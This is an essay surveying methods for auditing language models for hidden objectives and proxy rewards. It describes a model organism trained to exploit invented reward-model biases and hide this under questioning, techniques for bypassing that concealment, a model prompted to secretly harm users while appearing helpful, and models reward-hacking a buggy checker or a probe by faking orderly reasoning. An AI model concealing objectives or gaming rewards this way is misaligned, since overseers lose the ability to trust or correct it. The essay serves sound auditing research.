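To test whether auditors can find an unknown objective, researchers can plant one in a model, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and that further training taught it to hide this. One claim was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model's hidden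 objective was to exploit these supposed biases.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams of people investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Kocher and colleagues add that the search could fail even after tens of hours of work.

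*AuditBench* borrows two techniques from this audit. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the model continues plain text with no chat format. Both try to bypass the assistant character, which had learned to keep the objective secret. They may reveal what the model knows about reward models, but neither estimates value. The audit shows that people can find a planted objective, but it provides no evidence that a value readout would help them.

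The open replication, built from Llama 3.3 70B, would allow such a test. *When Are Concealment Features Learned* describes versions saved after each of three training stages:

1. The model trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models.
2. DPO trained it to exploit those biases.
3. Further training taught it to resist interrogation.

An auditor could write pairs of recipes, one with chocolate that doesn't suit the dish and one without, and compare the readings after each stage. If the readings for the chocolate versions rose after the first stage, the readout would be responding to the training text about rewards. If they rose only after the second stage, that would connect the readout to what DPO had rewarded.

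The model's answers alone reveal little about the biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the replicated model admitted to exploiting them 0% of the time when questioned in a simple way. Outside reviewers can't recognize the biases from the answers either, because the biases are made up, so a recipe with chocolate, for example, looks like any other recipe.

### Changes in logits on unrelated text

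Kocher and colleagues found traces of the objective without asking the model about it. They ran the replicated model and the original Llama on the same ordinary text and compared their logits. With their recommended settings, the procedure works as follows:

1. Take the first 30 token positions of 1,000 texts from the web.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit for every possible next token from the trained model's logit.
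3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists.

Adding the same number to every logit at a position doesn't change which tokens rose most, so the method avoids the offset problem that affects value estimates from logits.

The most frequent tokens were versions of "AI", followed by words like "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and the names of chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Different texts revealed different biases. For example, Spanish and multilingual texts brought up color words, which fits a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color.

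These tokens identify subjects, but they don't show what the model treats as good. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" both rose, although one claim was that reward models penalize a certain feature in Kotlin code and the other was that they reward chocolate. Both words probably rose because the training documents discussed them. The documents' formatting can also affect the tokens. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the style of the documents' headings.

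The researchers already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens. They connected "math" to the claim that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that math can be difficult. An auditor who saw only the word "math" would be unlikely to guess that bias. The method is therefore better at suggesting candidates than at confirming them. An auditor who notices "chocolate" can then write pairs of recipes to test for a bias.

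### Comparing tools on many planted behaviors

One planted objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or writing code that handles only the test cases. The models learned these behaviors from either example conversations or invented documents, and were then trained in one of two ways not to confess to them.

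An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
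| Conversations from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internal activity helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. None of the tools was a value readout, so the benchmark can't measure how well one would do. The behaviors may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because each came from training on a single topic.

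The benchmark also revealed a problem that would affect value readouts: even a readout that points to the right evidence is of little use until someone forms the right hypothesis. In a model trained to write code only for the test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior.

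An auditor may need only better conversations to find some proxies. The agent found deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 when it could read Petri's conversations, although Petri made the agent worse overall.

### Evidence spread over many answers

A set of answers can also contain evidence that is too weak to notice in any one of them. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter chat model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model answered everyday questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Amram removed any answer that seemed harmful or unusual, then had the base version of the model score the rest:

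score = log probability after a description of a secretly harmful assistant − log probability after a neutral description

This score resembles the log ratio used to recover an implicit reward, except that it compares two descriptions under one model instead of comparing two models. Summed over 30 answers, the score distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without the instruction with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 when asked to judge the same answers, and the model that wrote them reached 0.36.

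Adding up evidence can make a large difference. Another test used the method to distinguish strings of numbers from a model told to love owls from those of a model told to love trains. The AUROC was 0.62 with one string and 0.96 with 30. The second figure is close to the roughly 0.95 expected if the strings provide independent evidence and the scores are normally distributed.

An auditor could write one description of a model that aims at quality and another of a model that aims at length, then score a large set of answers under both. But the method can compare only written descriptions. Amram also set the intention with a prompt, and an objective learned in training might leave different traces.

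### Inferring the reward from behavior

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to write less toxic text. They fitted a weighted sum of hidden states to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. For each pair, let

x = score of the non-toxic sentence − score of the toxic sentence

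The loss depends on x, the non-toxic sentence's score minus the toxic sentence's score. It is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative. If the non-toxic sentence scores 3 and the toxic one scores 1, the loss is −2. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 4, so a wrong ranking raises the loss twice as much as a correct ranking by the same margin lowers it.

The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They also worked as training rewards. In the smaller model, the original reward had lowered the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the recovered reward lowered it to 6.2%.

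But the researchers had already sorted the sentences by toxicity, so the fit would have picked out toxicity even if training had rewarded something else that usually accompanies polite text. They found that adding toxic words to a harmless sentence made its score negative, but a reward that only penalized certain words would produce the same result. A better test would compare the scores of a complaint that quotes an insult and a cruel message in polite language.

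Joselowitz and colleagues also found that different rewards fitted about equally well. They saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these versions were similarly accurate, but some mainly penalized toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the versions. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know which reward training used. This is another case of the identifiability problem that affects rewards read from probabilities.

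Choosing which situations to test the model in can help identify its goal, but only to a limited extent. Arghal and colleagues point out that such experiments can identify a goal in principle if the agent sees everything relevant, chooses perfectly for its goal and generalizes perfectly to new situations. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models.

Another approach is to fix a short list of goals and estimate how much each one counts. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a psychological theory of polite speech. A model read, for example, that someone thought a friend's cake deserved one star, then chose what that person would say. The theory explains each choice by

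total utility = weight₁ × information + weight₂ × kindness + weight₃ × impression

where "impression" measures how well the speaker conveys a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

The researchers estimated the weights at several points during preference training, using two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the dataset or the algorithm did. An auditor who saw only the final weights could therefore easily mistake a tendency inherited from the starting model for one that preference training rewarded.

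This method could detect a shift from honesty to kindness, which is close to the proxy of agreeing with the user. It couldn't detect a preference for length, because length isn't in the formula.

### Proxies nobody thought to list

Several methods search for candidates automatically. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses the answers a model gave at different stages of its training, along with the rewards for those answers. Suppose the list of objectives so far contains only accuracy, which predicts a reward of 0.5 for an answer that earned 0.9. The method collects the prompts with the largest errors of this kind and shows a language model how the answers changed during training. If they grew longer, the language model might propose length as an objective. The method keeps the proposal that most reduces the error, as long as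 language-model judges can score it consistently and its average score changes predictably over training. It then searches for the next objective.

For popular open reward models, the resulting lists accounted for over 90% of the reward's behavior. In a case study on safety, the method revealed that training had also encouraged the model to discuss illegal acts more freely, which other methods rarely detected. The method needs the reward and several saved versions of the model, so it suits developers better than outside auditors. It might also miss a proxy that is hard to describe in words.

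If the reward model is available, researchers can score every possible one-token answer, as in the comparison that turned up "Love" and "Freedom", so they don't have to list candidates in advance. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* and found biases that few people would have listed. The reward models overvalued common words. They also gave unduly low scores to words for some groups of people, including Black people and Jews, possibly because training to avoid harmful text had taught them to penalize any mention of these groups.

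A full search isn't practical for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens already allows about 66 billion two-token answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues therefore used an optimization method to look for longer answers with extreme scores, and found similar biases.

They also tried reading the probabilities of trained language models directly, but common first words such as "The" and "A" dominated the results. They note that other prompts might have worked better. The log ratio should remove much of this effect because it compares the trained model with a reference model.

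Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead had a language model propose possible biases and refine them repeatedly. They found that a leading open reward model often gave higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. An auditor could easily leave spacing off a list of proxies, but it is simple to test once suggested.

Testing more candidates produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 harmless candidates at the 5% level, about 50 will look like proxies by chance. To catch these, the auditor can select candidates using half of the answer pairs and confirm them on the other half. These searches mainly find biases in the reward model or the reward signal. A trained model may not have learned all of them, so the auditor still has to test each candidate on the model itself.

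### When a probe adds little

Researchers can also use probes to look for *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, but the obvious cases don't require a probe. In a small experiment, a half-billion-parameter model was trained against an arithmetic checker with a planted bug that made it accept a certain wrong answer. The prompt contained that answer as a hint, and the model soon learned to copy it. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the model's answer with the hint caught every case. The probe didn't provide an early warning either, since its AUROC was only 0.565 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to write.

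A probe would be more useful if the model disguised the copied answer with plausible work. But when the checker also required several lines of calculation, the model got better at arithmetic instead of learning to fake the work. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes produces, and this model did not produce convincing fake work, though a larger one might.

The result may not extend to tasks without a checker. When a learned reward model gives the scores, a good answer and an exploit can both score highly, and they may be hard to tell apart from the text alone. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore proposes a detector that reads the reward model's hidden states. One network searches for exploits while the detector learns to recognize them, so the detector can learn only from the exploits that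 the search finds.

### Training against a readout

If a probe predicts correctness well, developers may be tempted to use it as the reward. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to combine three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. After the model had trained with an ordinary checker, a linear probe at the end of its reasoning distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

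The probe worked well for choosing among answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The researchers then continued training with the probe's score as the reward, while the checker measured accuracy without affecting training:

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
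| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

A second run began from a model trained only to imitate example solutions. Its probe score also reached 0.99, while its accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

In this second run, the model learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step" and words like "verified". In the model trained with the checker, 15% of attempts had at least three of these signs, and the number of signs correlated with correctness at 0.32. After training on the probe, every attempt had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

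Training on the probe's score produced the disagreements an auditor has to look for. Orderly style and correctness had partly coincided in the original answers, but the trained model gave answers with only the style. Similarly, the policy that Li and colleagues trained on their critic's raw score exploited that score's length bias. A developer could train a disposable copy of a model on a readout to find out what the readout tracks. But this requires an independent measure of quality, and the copy may exploit only one of the readout's flaws. In the first run, the model raised its score by rambling and giving many answers, while in the second it gave only one answer.

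Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training gave the probe's direction a causal role. Before training on the probe, steering along this direction changed accuracy no more than steering in a random direction did. After training, steering along it at one strength gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than random steering did. This evidence is weak because chance differences of around 6 points are common with about 97 test cases, and at twice the strength, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with random steering.

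In safer designs, the probe cannot override the checker. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's score, which was 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer could earn no more than 0.1 however high the probe's score. Accuracy stayed stable, and a small gain over ordinary training could have been due to chance. They also propose using a probe only to estimate the expected reward, as POISE does, so that the model gains nothing by raising the probe's score.

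An auditor's readout has no such protection if developers train the model to score well on it. The model may learn to avoid the signs that the readout detects while keeping the proxy objective. The safest readout for an audit is therefore one that was not used in training.

### A proxy that always accompanies the goal

The length test works because length and quality give different rankings for 150 of the 1,000 pairs. If they always gave the same ranking, the test couldn't distinguish length from quality. Finding no disagreements in 1,000 random pairs would suggest that they make up less than about 0.3% of such data, but it wouldn't show how common they will be when people use the model for something else.

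If length and quality coincided in the training data, the auditor can write new pairs that separate them, such as a precise answer of one sentence and a vague answer of three paragraphs. The readout's values for these pairs show how the model, or the probe, generalizes from the training data. They don't show that training rewarded length instead of quality, because training rewarded both equally. Copies of the model trained with different random seeds might generalize differently, so testing several copies would show whether the result depends on the training data or on chance.

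Sometimes the auditor can't write such pairs because nobody can tell which answer is better. Suppose people rewarded a model for proofs that convinced them, and they have never knowingly approved a false one. To separate "convincing" from "correct", the auditor needs a false proof that would convince these people and a way to know it is false. In mathematics, a proof checker can detect the error. For advice about a business decision, the auditor might have to wait years for the outcome.

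### Habits without values

A model can also favor a proxy without representing it as good. Suppose preference training made the equation solver end every solution with a long summary because answers with summaries scored well. The solver may write the summary simply because training made a summary likely at the end of a solution, just as Hayden and Niv's actor can choose an action without storing its value.

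The log ratio would detect this habit, since training made summaries more probable, but a probe for expected success might show no change when the summary begins. An auditor who relied on the probe could wrongly conclude that the model has no bias toward long answers. The model in Arghal and colleagues' grids may also have moved toward the useless key out of habit, having learned from games and stories in which keys matter.

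An auditor can separate the two explanations by changing how the summary affects the score. For example, the auditor could state in the prompt that the checker rejects any solution over 100 words. A model that writes summaries to earn a higher score should then stop, while one with a fixed habit may continue. But a model could also stop because it takes the remark as an instruction, so this test is most informative when the model keeps writing summaries.

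It also helps to test the model with a new way to satisfy the proxy. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that the replicated model's behavior generalized, and takes this as a sign that the model had internalized its objective. A collection of separate habits can't easily explain why a model would exploit a bias it has read about but never practiced exploiting. However, a general habit of doing whatever reward models are said to score highly could explain it, without the model estimating any reward.

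An auditor who only wants to know whether a model pads its answers doesn't have to settle this question. The answer matters more for predicting what the model will do in unfamiliar situations. The solver's habit would probably have no effect on a task that doesn't end in a solution, whereas a model that aimed for longer answers would add something else.
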